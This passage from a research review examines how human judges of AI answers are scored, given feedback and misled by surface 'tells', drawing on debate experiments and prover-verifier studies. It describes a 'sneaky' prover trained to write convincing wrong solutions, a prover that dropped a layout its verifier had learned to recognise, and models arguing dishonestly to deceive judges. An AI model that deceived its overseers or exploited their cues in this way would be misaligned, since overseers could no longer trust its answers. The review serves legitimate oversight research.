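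Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paying people for accurate beliefs worked better than not paying them, and others in which proper rules worked better than improper ones. Their own results are also consistent with paying people, since the students who reported most truthfully were still playing for the $8 prize. The best-supported approach so far is to use a proper rule, tell judges that honest reporting gives them the best result, and leave the formula off the screen. Researchers would need to test this on judges of AI answers, who may not believe a promise about a rule they can't see.

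### Comparing confidence between studies

The debate experiments differ too much for a direct comparison of their confidence figures.

| Experiment | What judges could report | What the report affected |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn debate | Seven positions, including abstaining | Bonuses and penalties of up to 60 cents |
| Michael and colleagues | A probability, updated each round | Place on a leaderboard |
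| Khan and colleagues, main experiment | 55% to 95%, in steps of 5 points | Neither pay nor a visible score |

A judge who is 99% sure can report 99% in the second experiment but has to report 95% in the third, which would make the judge look less confident there. In the first experiment, a report of "complete confidence" could mean anything above 67% or 81%, depending on the payment scheme. Applying one scoring formula to all the data afterwards would not make the reports comparable, because the judges chose them under different rules.

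Comparing studies by which answer judges favoured is safer than comparing them by reported confidence. A judge who is 90% sure of an answer but reports 80% still favours the same answer, so accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy is still not directly comparable if only one study lets judges abstain, because that study's results leave out the hardest cases.

Comparing judges' confidence on two formats is more reliable within one study than across studies, as long as both formats use the same scale and score. The size of the gap may still be wrong. Suppose judges are really 90% sure on format A and 75% sure on format B, but they move every report a quarter of the way towards 50%. They would report 80% and about 69%, so a 15-point gap would shrink to about 11 points.

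Danz and colleagues found a case where this kind of distortion changed a conclusion. They repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants did not see the numbers behind the scoring rule, men were more overconfident than women, and this helped explain the difference in entry, as in the original study. The gap in reported confidence disappeared when participants saw the numbers, although men still entered more often.

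## What happens when judges return for many sessions and are told whether they were right?

Judges who learn whether they were right usually become more accurate on the kind of output they are judging. In the best controlled comparison, people who were told after each decision whether it was right were correct about ten percentage points more often than people who weren't, over just 17 decisions. But they were telling AI text from human text, not checking answers. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that judges have become better at finding errors, since they may only have learned how many of the answers are wrong. Over many sessions, judges also get bored as well as gaining practice. If they see some outputs early on and others weeks later, either effect can be mistaken for a difference between the outputs.

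### Two opposite policies

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately kept their judges inexperienced. They wanted to know whether training a large language model, the prover, to write solutions that a far smaller model, the verifier, could check would also make those solutions easier for people to check. The prover solved grade-school maths problems. On some problems they instructed it to be helpful and rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. On others they instructed it to be "sneaky" and rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Each round of training after the first began with a new verifier trained partly on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

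In the main experiment, 75 people judged solutions, with 45 seconds for each. The instructions said not to use scratch paper, calculators, chatbots or the internet. Nobody worked for more than four hours in total, a cap meant "to prevent learning and fatigue effects". The researchers paid for completed work, not for accuracy, and never told the judges whether they were right. After removing the four apparent guessers, they report 15,983 judgments, more than 200 per person.

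Judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as the prover trained. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the ones the model had written before training, and more of them were correct. The researchers also trained a model only to get right answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually unintelligible, and judges became slower and less accurate on them.

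This policy suits a study of ordinary readers, who don't know the habits of the model they are checking.

Michael and colleagues, by contrast, showed the judge and the debaters the correct answer after every session and had them fill in a form. On it, judges explained why they had been right or wrong and how sound their reasoning looked in hindsight. The team also held regular group meetings to review debates that had gone wrong. They wanted judges to correct their mistakes quickly, so that a few hundred sessions would come as close as possible to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. We learn little about how well debate works between skilled people if the judge keeps falling for a trick that one correction would fix.

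The researchers acknowledge that people who use a real AI debate system may not get such feedback, but their plan for training AI systems through debate includes continuous feedback for the human judges.

| | Kirchner and colleagues, main experiment | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 75 | 19 |
| Length of service | At most 4 hours | Up to about 7 months |
| Average judgments per judge | Over 200 | About 22 |
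| Correctness feedback | None | After every session |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Place on a leaderboard |

The judges who came back for months made about a tenth as many decisions as those who worked for a few hours, but they thought about each one for much longer and learned the outcome. Studies should therefore report separately how long judges served, how many judgments they made and how much feedback they received.

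Learning the answer to one question about a story may help a judge with the next question about that story. Michael and colleagues therefore let each person judge only one question per story, and discussed a story in the group only after everyone had finished with it.

The meetings helped both sides, because the same people judged and debated. Judges learned to demand a lot of evidence from a lone consultant, and to describe how the story might support the other answer so that the consultant had to disprove it. Dishonest consultants learned that they could say the story contained no evidence for the other answer. If accuracy had stayed flat over the months, judges and the people arguing dishonestly might have been improving at the same rate.

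### A pilot that lasted a month

Before their main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues ran a pilot in which 10 people judged solutions over about a month, with one minute per solution. These included solutions from the sneaky prover and from a prover trained differently, which was rewarded for convincing the verifier whether or not the solution was correct.

The judges assessed all the solutions from training round 0 first, then those from round 1, and so on. By the later rounds, they had more practice and were perhaps more bored. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data, and label the results as coming from a "potentially flawed campaign".

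The problem is that the pilot measured several effects added together:

measured change = change due to the solutions + gain from practice − loss from fatigue

The judges' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. This fall could have quite different explanations. The most obvious is that the prover had learned to hide its errors better.

| Invented example | Change due to the solutions | Effect of a month's judging | Measured change |
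|---|---|---|---|
| No practice or fatigue | −10 points | 0 | −10 points |
| Fatigue | 0 | −10 points | −10 points |
| Practice | −16 points | +6 points | −10 points |

Fatigue alone could have caused the fall, even if the later errors were no harder to find. If judges instead got better with practice, their improvement would have hidden part of a larger fall. We can't tell from the data which happened, because every judge had done more judging by the time they saw a later round.

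A change in strictness would have the same effect. Judging a wrong solution accurately means rejecting it, so a judge who becomes more willing to accept solutions in general will look less accurate on the sneaky prover's work, even if they can spot errors as well as before. This could easily happen over a month in which the solutions become tidier. The early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, and a judge who got used to rejecting those might become less strict once they disappeared.

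Other evidence suggests that the errors became harder to find. The researchers had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The lowest score within a solution stayed very low, so each still contained a clear flaw, but the average score rose over the rounds, so more of the surrounding text was sound. Because GPT-4's ratings don't depend on what the ten human judges had done earlier in the month, the fall in human accuracy is probably at least partly real. How much of it is real is much less certain, since GPT-4's ratings may not match the judgments of people with one minute to decide.

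Three published results rest on the pilot:

- The fall in human accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions.
- Human accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions when the verifier was as large as the prover.
- The lack of any significant change in human accuracy over three rounds of training for convincingness alone.

The result about sneaky solutions matters most, because the paper's abstract presents it as a main finding alongside the rise in accuracy on helpful solutions. The main experiment included no sneaky solutions, so the pilot is the only human evidence for it. The finding of no significant change is just as ambiguous, because practice could have offset a real decline, or fatigue a real improvement.

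The rise in accuracy on helpful solutions is better supported. In the main experiment, the researchers assigned solutions to judges at random and gave each person a balanced set from every stage of training, so practice and tiredness should have affected every stage about equally. This assignment protected the comparison between stages more than the four-hour cap did. The cap was mainly useful for keeping overall accuracy close to what a newcomer would achieve.

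### The order of formats in the debate experiment

The NYU debate experiment has a milder version of the same problem. Michael and colleagues began collecting human debates in February 2023, developed the consultancy format in June and added AI debaters in July. Many of the judges had been judging debates for months before they met their first consultant.

This could bias the comparison between debate and consultancy in either direction. If judging skill carries over from one format to another, the consultancies had more experienced judges, and debate's real lead is larger than the ten points reported. If the skill is specific to a format, the judges were practised at debate but new to consultancy, and debate's lead is exaggerated. The consultants were also new to their role, which would have made the dishonest ones easier to catch. Once the group meetings became regular, they mostly covered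 consultancies and AI debaters, so the judges had more coaching on those than on human debates.

It isn't clear which of these effects was largest. The statistical model described earlier adjusts for who judged each session, but not for how many sessions that person had already judged. Crowdworkers in the single-turn debate experiment improved by about four points with practice, and an effect of that size would matter for a ten-point gap that was only just statistically significant.

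The comparison between human and AI debaters has the same weakness, because judges met the AI debaters last, after practising on people and while sharing tips on how to expose a model. Judges' relative skill varied far more in AI consultancies than in any other setting, as we would expect if some judges had worked out how to question a model and others hadn't. However, 76 sessions are too few to estimate this variation well.

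### What judges can learn from feedback

The simplest thing feedback can teach judges is how many of the answers are wrong. Knowing this can raise their accuracy a good deal even if they don't get any better at checking.

Suppose a judge forms an impression of how suspicious each output is. Wrong outputs seem on average 1.5 standard deviations more suspicious than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so the judge has to choose a level of suspicion above which to reject an output. A judge who assumes that only 20% of outputs are wrong should set that level high. If half are actually wrong, the level is too high, and the judge will soon learn this from feedback.

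| Share of outputs the judge believes are wrong | False acceptances | False rejections | Accuracy when half are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 5% | 69% |
| 50% | 23% | 23% | 77% |

The judge gains eight points and misses far fewer errors, but is no better at telling a suspicious output from a sound one. The stricter rule may also lower accuracy elsewhere. If the same judge moves to a job where 20% of outputs are wrong, accuracy is 77% under the stricter rule and would have been 85% under the old one. A researcher could teach the same lesson in one sentence by telling every judge at the start what share of outputs are wrong.

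Judges who get feedback also learn what counts as an error in the answer key. In the maths study, judges had to assess whether the whole solution was valid, but the researchers classed a solution as correct if its final answer was right. A judge who rejected a solution for a faulty step would count as wrong if the final answer was correct. With feedback, judges would have learned to ignore such steps, which would have raised their measured accuracy but made them worse at the task in the instructions.

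A faulty answer key makes this worse for good judges. Michael and colleagues' estimated ceiling of 92.5% implies that a perfect judge would reject roughly 7.5% of the answers in the key. Imagine a judge who is really right 90% of the time, regardless of whether the key is. The chance that the key marks this judge as wrong is

0.90 × 0.075 + 0.10 × 0.925 = 0.16

The first term, 0.0675, covers cases where the judge was right and the key was wrong, so about 42% of the messages saying "you were wrong" would be false. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because the researchers reviewed the wrong verdicts in human debates and attributed only 13% of them to a bad question. But the share of these messages that are false rises as judges become more accurate.

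**Calibration** is harder to learn, because a single result is weak evidence of whether 90% was the right level of confidence. Michael and colleagues' judges received feedback after every session and were still overconfident at the top of the scale, where only 88% of their verdicts were right. At that rate, a judge has a 28% chance of getting ten such verdicts in a row right and seeing no sign of overconfidence. The judges had about 22 sessions each, spread across all levels of confidence, so many didn't have enough results to learn from.

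Feedback can also improve judges' **real checking skill**, but telling them only "right" or "wrong" teaches them little. A judge who learns that an accepted solution was wrong still has to find the error, and a 45-second limit may leave no time to look for it. The forms and group meetings in the debate experiment probably helped more, because people discussed why a verdict had gone wrong.

Finally, feedback can teach judges **tells**, surface features that accompany wrong answers in one set of outputs but are not themselves errors. In the early rounds of the maths study, for example, even a very small model could learn to distinguish the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's. Attentive people with feedback might have noticed some of the same differences.

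Any of the five lessons can raise measured accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show which ones the judges learned. As with bonuses, separate error rates would at least reveal judges who had only become stricter.

### Slow and fast feedback in the two-turn debates

In the pilot of Parrish and colleagues' two-turn debate study, judges learned their accuracy and earnings only some days after finishing all their tasks. In the main experiment, they saw their bonus for each question as soon as they finished it. The researchers hoped this would help judges match their confidence to their accuracy. They couldn't show the bonus after the first of a judge's two verdicts, because it would have given away the answer.

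It's impossible to tell how much the faster feedback helped, because for the main experiment the researchers also kept only the better judges from the pilot and let them see the story before their first verdict. The result about arguments is more reliable, since judges got feedback in the same way whether or not they saw arguments.

A judge who abstained on both verdicts also couldn't tell from the bonus whether they would have been right, because abstaining earned the same amount whichever answer was correct. The questions that judges declined were the ones on which they most needed to know whether their doubts were justified. Showing the correct answer along with the bonus would have solved this.

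### Experiments on recognising AI text

Two experiments show more directly how people change when they get feedback. In both, people tried to recognise text written by a language model. This task differs from checking an answer because readers have no claim to verify and can legitimately use style as evidence of who wrote the text. In a verification experiment, a judge who relied on style would be using a tell, a cue that can give away the right verdict without the judge checking the answer.

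In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. One passage in each pair was the real continuation of a text, and the other was a continuation of the same text by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants said which passage was easier to read, which they thought a person had written, and how confident they were. After each of 17 pairs, a randomly chosen group learned whether they were right and saw both passages labelled. The others saw only their overall results at the end.

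| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| 95% confidence interval | 62.4% to 67.8% | 52.0% to 58.7% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Accuracy rose over the session only in the group with feedback. The estimated improvement was 0.053 per pair on the log-odds scale, or roughly a rise from 55% at the start to 74% at the end. This estimate is rough because accuracy varied a lot from pair to pair. Without feedback, accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. So practice alone didn't help here, though a session of 20 short trials can't show what happens to people who judge for a month.

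The speed of the improvement suggests that people were dropping a bad assumption more than building a skill. Most thought the more readable passage was the human one, but they found the human passage more readable in only about 30% of pairs. Someone who always chose the less readable passage would therefore have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the feedback group's average. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, apparently because they stuck to a mistaken strategy such as choosing the more readable passage.

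The feedback group still tended to pick the more readable passage as human, but less strongly. Milička and colleagues also found that people without feedback relied on expectations about style, for example that AI text is formal and tightly connected. Those expectations influenced people who got feedback much less.

Feedback changed when people felt confident, though average confidence was about the same in both groups. Without feedback, people were less accurate the more confident they were, and at the highest confidence level they were right less than half the time. With feedback, the most confident answers were mostly right, but the link between confidence and accuracy was not significant in the statistical model. The safest reading is that feedback removed a harmful kind of overconfidence. This is encouraging for verification experiments, but correcting one widespread misconception is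 probably easier than learning how sure to be about many different kinds of error.

The other experiment suggests that feedback alone may not be enough. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) turned the task into a game for university students on an artificial intelligence course. Players read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to spot where a language model had taken over from the human author. They earned five points for picking the exact sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for guessing too early. After each round, all players saw whether the human or the model had written each sentence.

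One group received a fixed amount of course credit for playing for 30 minutes, and their scores didn't improve with the number of rounds played (correlation −0.06). Scores did improve with more rounds (correlation 0.42) in another group, whose members earned credit in proportion to their points and received a detailed guide to spotting machine-written text. Both groups saw the right answers, so that feedback alone can't explain the difference.

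The credit, the guide or both could explain the difference, because Dugan and colleagues changed them together. The groups were also two sections of a class rather than randomly assigned, and the second had a reason to play for much longer, since a student scoring the average of about two points a round needed around 240 rounds to earn full credit. The guide probably helped. In a survey afterwards, whether students reported reading it predicted their scores better than any other answer, though students who read guides may be more diligent anyway. The models in the game, mostly versions of GPT-2, are now very old, so the scores don't show how well people would recognise current AI text.

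Training also has limits when the difference is hard to see. Dugan and colleagues note that in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, trained evaluators reached only about 55% accuracy on text by the later model GPT-3. Judges of AI answers would face the same limit if they lacked the time or knowledge to see what made an answer wrong.

Some players in the game learned that they could earn points with no effort by always choosing the last sentence, since a late guess still scored if it was close enough. In a ten-sentence passage this earns about 1.5 points a round, compared with an average of 2.08 for players who were trying. The researchers had to filter out those results. Judges who see their scores in a verification experiment could find similar shortcuts, which would be harder to detect if they produced a believable mixture of acceptances and rejections.

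## Do judges learn to find errors, or to recognise tells?

Practised judges probably learn both to find errors and to recognise tells, and their accuracy on familiar outputs can't show how much of each they have learned. The difference matters when the outputs change. A judge who has learned to redo the arithmetic will catch a bad sum from any model, but one who has learned that a particular model rambles when it is wrong will do badly once the models stop rambling.

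The verification experiments covered so far didn't measure how much of their judges' success came from learning to find errors and how much came from learning to recognise tells. The most direct evidence is the advice that judges in the NYU debate experiment gave each other, some of which was about one model's habits. Evidence on whether such learning carries over to new models comes mainly from people who try to recognise AI text. It is fairly encouraging, though one expert's method stopped working almost completely.

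### What counts as a tell

A surface feature F is a tell if it meets two conditions. It has to be informative in the set of outputs at hand, meaning that

P(F | wrong) ≠ P(F | correct)

and repairing the feature must not repair the answer. This suggests a simple test. Edit the feature out, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer is now right.

An early solution by Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover, the model they rewarded for convincing wrong answers, shows how the test works. The problem is to find how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after someone sells 60% of them. The solution discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and whether the seller's relatives pressured him. This rambling is a tell, because removing it wouldn't make the solution reach the right answer, 48.

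In a later problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and 400 square feet to the gallon. The solution is tidy and almost entirely correct, but it works out 1,150 / 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate pays $75. The faulty division is a real error, because correcting it makes the rest of the solution right.

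Useful habits are different from both. They are things the judge does, such as recomputing a figure or asking for evidence, that bring out information bearing on the answer. In one NYU debate, the question was why a Russian spy in a story had sold small arms to some Cubans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance, then asked both sides for specific passages and their context. The honest debater quoted a later scene in which the spy plants an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car to frame them. The judge ended at 99% for the right answer, because the honest side's evidence came later in the story and the opponent hadn't contested it. The judge's requests would have been sensible whoever the debaters were.

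Some cues, such as an argument having very few quotations, are harder to classify. A true claim is still true without a quotation, so the lack of quotations fails the editing test and is not an error. But a story usually contains less evidence for a wrong answer than for the right one, so dishonest advisers have a reason to quote less.

How much the judge should conclude depends on the adviser. Suppose, to invent some figures, that one model quotes sparsely in 80% of the sessions where it argues for a wrong answer and in 50% of those where it argues for the right one. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, sparse quotation raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 50% to

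0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

If another model quotes little 80% of the time, whichever side it argues, seeing few quotes should leave the judge 50% confident in each answer. A judge can always reasonably remain unconvinced by an argument without evidence. But treating the missing evidence as a sign that the *other* answer is right relies on a tell, because it assumes that an honest adviser would have quoted more.

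Even a real error in a debater's argument, such as an exposed falsehood, doesn't settle which answer is right. Michael and colleagues found that honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied because it seemed like a good tactic. In two of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the opponent had exposed a false statement by the honest side.

A slow reply is a tell, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write. The software therefore showed the judge neither speech until both were ready. The judge can still notice how long a lone consultant takes, since there is no second speech to wait for.

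Tells can also come from the questions. The NYU judges had to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, and the researchers told them how the questions were created. A judge could in principle learn the writers' habits, which would not help with a question from a real user. There is little sign of this in the data, as the judges nearly always started with close to 50% confidence in each answer.

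### How a tell affects a score

A tell can produce a large improvement that disappears as soon as the outputs change. In this invented example, 40% of the outputs carry a tell, and a judge who knows it gets 95% of those right. The judge gets 65% of the other outputs right by ordinary checking. Total accuracy is

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.77

| Invented example | Accuracy on the 40% with the tell | Accuracy on the other 60% | Total |
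|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs like those in practice | 95% | 65% | 77% |
| The tell disappears | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| The tell reverses | 5% | 65% | 41% |

When the tell disappears, the judge has to check those outputs like any others. When it reverses, the judge still trusts it, but it now points to the wrong verdict, so the judge does worse than chance. Someone whose checking had really improved from 65% to 77% would score the same as this judge on the practice outputs and could keep that score on new ones.

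There is a realistic danger that tells will reverse if a model learns to persuade judges. If judges have come to associate plentiful quotation with honesty, a model rewarded for convincing them of wrong answers may learn to fill those answers with quotations, whether or not the quotations support the claim.

A tell can also distort a comparison of formats. If format A shows the tell and format B hides it, the judge in this example would score 77% on A and 65% on B, despite checking equally well in both. A researcher might wrongly conclude that A makes errors easier to find, but the 12-point lead would disappear with the next model.

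### What the debate judges advised each other

Michael and colleagues published the advice that came out of their group meetings, much of which would help with any adviser. Judges recommended demanding plenty of evidence from a lone consultant and asking for particular passages by line number, including passages from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned. A dishonest consultant who has to explain a passage they didn't choose may contradict themselves. The judges also advised against believing debaters just because they engage with the judge, which would be relying on a tell.

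The advice about GPT-4 was more specific to the model. Judges recommended asking it to summarise the whole story, because a model arguing for the wrong answer might reveal the right one. Asking it about the other answer often had the same effect. They also said the models were "bad at spin", so they advised treating very few quotations, or quotations unrelated to the claims around them, as signs of dishonesty.

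An accurate summary is real evidence about the story, so asking for one is not strictly looking for a tell. But it works only on a poor liar. GPT-4 had been trained to be helpful and honest, and the researchers suggest that this may partly explain why it argued so badly for wrong answers. A better liar would give a false summary, which would mislead a judge who had learned to trust summaries.

Judges have better reason to doubt a consultant whose quotations don't support the claims than one who quotes little, because a mismatch is a flaw in the argument itself. Quoting little looks like a weak sign of dishonesty for GPT-4 in particular. As a consultant, it used an average of 169 characters of new quotation per round out of a possible 500, while human consultants used 402. These averages combine honest and dishonest sessions, so GPT-4 seems to have quoted little in general. About a quarter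 of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% for human consultants. An honest GPT-4 consultant could therefore easily have looked dishonest.

The accuracy figures are consistent with this. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies where GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but in only 74% of those where it argued for the right one. With human consultants, judges were less accurate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and were deceived in 40% of those cases.

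| Consultant | Judge right when consultant honest | Judge right when consultant dishonest | Consultant's answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 88% | 60% | About 64% of sessions |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | About 44% of sessions |

(The figure of 88% and the last column are estimates, which assume that half of the sessions were honest.)

Judges were much more suspicious of GPT-4 than of people. That suspicion explains a good part of their success against its lies, but it also led them to reject more of its honest answers. They may also have been somewhat better at telling honest answers from lies with GPT-4, since their overall accuracy was slightly higher than with people, though not significantly so. With only about 38 sessions of each kind, the difference in accuracy between honest and dishonest GPT-4 consultancies could be due to chance. The difference between dishonest GPT-4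 (87%) and dishonest people (60%) is less likely to be due to chance.

These results suggest, but don't prove, that judges had learned some of GPT-4's habits, as we'd expect when they saw the correct answer after every session. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches the model in a clumsy lie has strong evidence that it is on the wrong side, while some doubt always remains about an honest model. A clumsy lie often involves a real contradiction, so part of the 87% must reflect sound checking. The researchers didn't record how often judges followed the advice, or compare judges before and after they heard it.

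There are also signs of judges relying on tells in the error analysis. The researchers labelled three of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debates, and two of the 25 in human consultancies, as cases where the judge had put too much weight on superficial behaviour that seemed typical of an honest debater. A separate label, for judges who fell for rhetoric and style, applied to two cases in each format. These numbers are small, but the researchers labelled only mistakes, so the counts leave out every case where a tell led to the right verdict. If a tell works most of the time in the set at hand, this kind of analysis will miss most of its influence.

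Sharing advice can also lead judges to make the same mistakes. When judges discover their own cues, a change in the outputs may fool only some of them, but a group that has agreed to distrust answers with few quotations may all misjudge an honest model that quotes little.

### Tells in the training of a model verifier

The same problem arises when the judge is a model, and researchers can then look for tells directly. After the first round of training, Kirchner and colleagues' verifier learned partly from the helpful prover's solutions, which were mostly right, and the sneaky prover's, which were mostly wrong. Any sign of which prover wrote a solution therefore also indicated whether it was probably right. If the two provers laid out their solutions differently, a verifier could get most of its training examples right by learning to recognise the layouts, without learning any mathematics.

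To find out how different the solutions were, the researchers trained a very small classifier to identify which prover had written each one. They trained a new classifier for the provers after every 400 steps of the provers' training. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen sneaky solution as more likely to be sneaky than a randomly chosen helpful one. An AUC of 1 means that it always ranks the pair correctly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round and stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last round.

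The reward probably explains the change. In the main version of the training, both provers received a penalty for any solution that the verifier rated less convincing than average. Once the verifier had learned to recognise the sneaky prover's layout, a solution with that layout would have received the penalty, so the sneaky prover had to drop it and start writing like the helpful one.

Another version of the training rewarded the provers first for getting the answer right or wrong as instructed, and only then for being convincing. The classifier could easily separate the two provers' solutions throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the provers quickly settled into distinct styles, giving the verifier obvious tells that taught it nothing about correctness. The verifier also didn't become steadily harder to fool from round to round. The researchers acknowledge that they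 may not have found the best settings for this version, and they didn't show its solutions to people.

We can't conclude that all tells had gone by the end of the main version. An AUC of 0.5 means that a very small classifier with few examples couldn't find one, but a larger model or an attentive person might. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) gives a possible example. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces with help from a chatbot, and about half received a warning that a detection tool would scan their work. Then 251 judges read pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, although none of the text features Tabach measured differed between the groups. The evidence is weak because the statistical test treated nearly 2,000 choices as independent, even though they concerned only 41 texts.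 One or two writers with an unusually natural style could have produced the result.

Recognising which model wrote a solution would not have helped the human judges in the main maths experiment, because they saw a balanced set of right and wrong solutions from each model. Judges are at greater risk of learning to recognise the source instead of finding errors in experiments that get their right answers from one source and their wrong answers from another.

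### Training that barely helps

Some kinds of training do not improve detection at all, let alone detection of text from new sources. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* compared three short trainings for recognising text by the language model GPT-3. One group of crowdworkers read instructions to look at repetition and factual accuracy, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. A second group practised on three passages and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. A third group did the same, but compared each practice passage with one from the other source, human or GPT-3. Each worker then judged five new passages. The training groups had 1,170 workers in total, and another 390 workers judged GPT-3 passages without training.

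| Training | Accuracy | Share of answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Written instructions | 52% | 49% |
| Practice examples | 55% | 65% |
| Paired practice examples | 53% | 53% |

Only the practice examples improved accuracy significantly, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news articles or recipes taken separately. The examples increased workers' certainty much more than their accuracy. Workers who practised on them marked 65% of their answers as definite but were right only 55% of the time.

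The practice examples changed what workers paid attention to. In samples of their explanations, the share of reasons about form, such as spelling and tone, fell from 47% to 33%, while the share about content rose from 25% to 50%. A researcher trying to steer judges away from tells would want this shift, but accuracy rose by only five points. Giving better reasons evidently doesn't guarantee more accurate judgments, at least when the text contains few errors to find.

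The practice passages came from the same model and the same kinds of writing as the test passages, so the experiment did not directly test judges on new sources. A comparison between models hints at how cues go out of date. Untrained workers were 62% accurate on stories by GPT-2 but only 48% accurate on stories by the newer GPT-3. Different people judged the two models, so the drop does not mean that anyone got worse at the task. But the workers judging GPT-3 still relied mostly on spelling, grammar and style, which no longer distinguished its stories from human ones.

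Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people the patterns that a computer had found. They used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half of them genuine and half written by crowdworkers who had only imagined a stay. A simple statistical model spotted the fakes with 86% accuracy, and a more complex one with 91%. Participants studied either guidelines taken from scientific papers or ten examples in which the computer had highlighted the telling words, then judged other reviews without help. Every kind of tutorial raised accuracy compared with no training, two of them significantly, but only to about 60%. When the computer kept highlighting words during the test, people scored above 70%.

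The word "Chicago" was one of the strongest signs of a fake hotel review. People who have never seen a hotel tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. Looking for that word wouldn't help with reviews of hotels in Boston, but people who haven't stayed at a hotel have few details to offer, and that could apply anywhere. The guidelines included a version of this broader point, that genuine reviews contain more concrete language about space and location, although a forger who read them could invent such details.

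The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so this experiment didn't test judges on a new source either. Lai and colleagues recognise the problem, and recommend that tutorials explain why a feature matters and prepare people for cases where the computer's patterns don't hold.

### Experts who met new models

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the best test of whether detection carries over. The researchers hired nine freelancers through Upwork to judge whether articles were written by humans or AI. Each batch contained 30 articles from American publications and 30 that a model wrote from the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers earned $2 per article, had to explain every verdict, and never learned whether they were right.

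On the first batch, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than chance. They flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones, and they were confident in their answers. Five people who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. These five then judged four more batches. The AI articles in one came from a different company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and those in another had been paraphrased to disguise them. Those in the last two came from o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study and that none of the five had used. For the final batch, the researchers also instructed o1-pro to sound more human.

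| Source of the AI articles | Average share detected by the five experts | Expert who relied on "AI vocabulary" | Expert who relied on informality | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 97% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 90% | 17% | 97% |
| o1-pro, humanised | 74% | 87% | 0% | 100% |

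The skill carried over well for four of the five experts. The fifth detected 87% of the AI articles in the first batch, but 17% of those by o1-pro and none of the humanised ones. In the final batch, this expert called 59 of the 60 articles human. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the expert relying too much on signs of informality. It is the clearest case here of a tell that stopped working, and the expert could not find out because nobody received feedback.

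Another expert looked especially for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", but didn't know which words Claude overused. On the Claude batch, this expert's detection rate fell to 80%, and they wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles, up from none. Three other experts who hadn't used Claude before still caught at least 93% of its articles. Depending heavily on one kind of cue seems to have been a bigger problem than not knowing the model.

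The majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, because the experts' methods failed on different batches. The experts also adapted without being told to. When judging articles by o1-pro, they wrote more about what made a text sound human, for example that journalists repeat "says" where a model varies the verb.

Five people are too few to show that frequent users in general have this ability. The researchers also looked for people with a similar background to their first high scorer. The experts' success came from experience that nobody controlled, and that experience may have included much informal feedback, since anyone who asks a model for a draft knows that the model wrote it. All of the models are now old.

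### Why some learned cues may last

The results from these experts give good reason to think that recognising tells can be useful even when a judge finds no errors. Formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings helped the experts with several models and remained useful despite attempts at disguise. Such cues may last because different models share their cause, perhaps similar training. Cues that come from the difficulty of lying could last for the same reason. A dishonest adviser has to fit a false story to real evidence, so gaps and contradictions should remain more common in arguments for the wrong answer even as models improve.

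A short-lived cue can also be useful to an organisation that checks the work of one known model, because its judges only need to be right about that model. If the model's wrong answers do tend to contain few quotations, judges should take this into account. They would need to test the cue again whenever the model changed, and should not assume that the resulting accuracy applies to other models.

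This defence is weakest when a model is rewarded for fooling the judge. Nobody trained the models in the authorship study to fool those five experts, but Kirchner and colleagues did train the sneaky prover against its verifier. Within a few rounds, a layout that had almost perfectly revealed the author became useless as a tell. Overseers who reward a model for answers they approve of would put it under similar pressure, even unintentionally.

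Cues to authorship may also be useless for checking answers. A model that overuses "crucial" will use it in right answers as well as wrong ones, so judges can't use the word to decide which to accept. Even if the experts' skill carried over to every new model, it might not help them find the faulty division in the paint problem.

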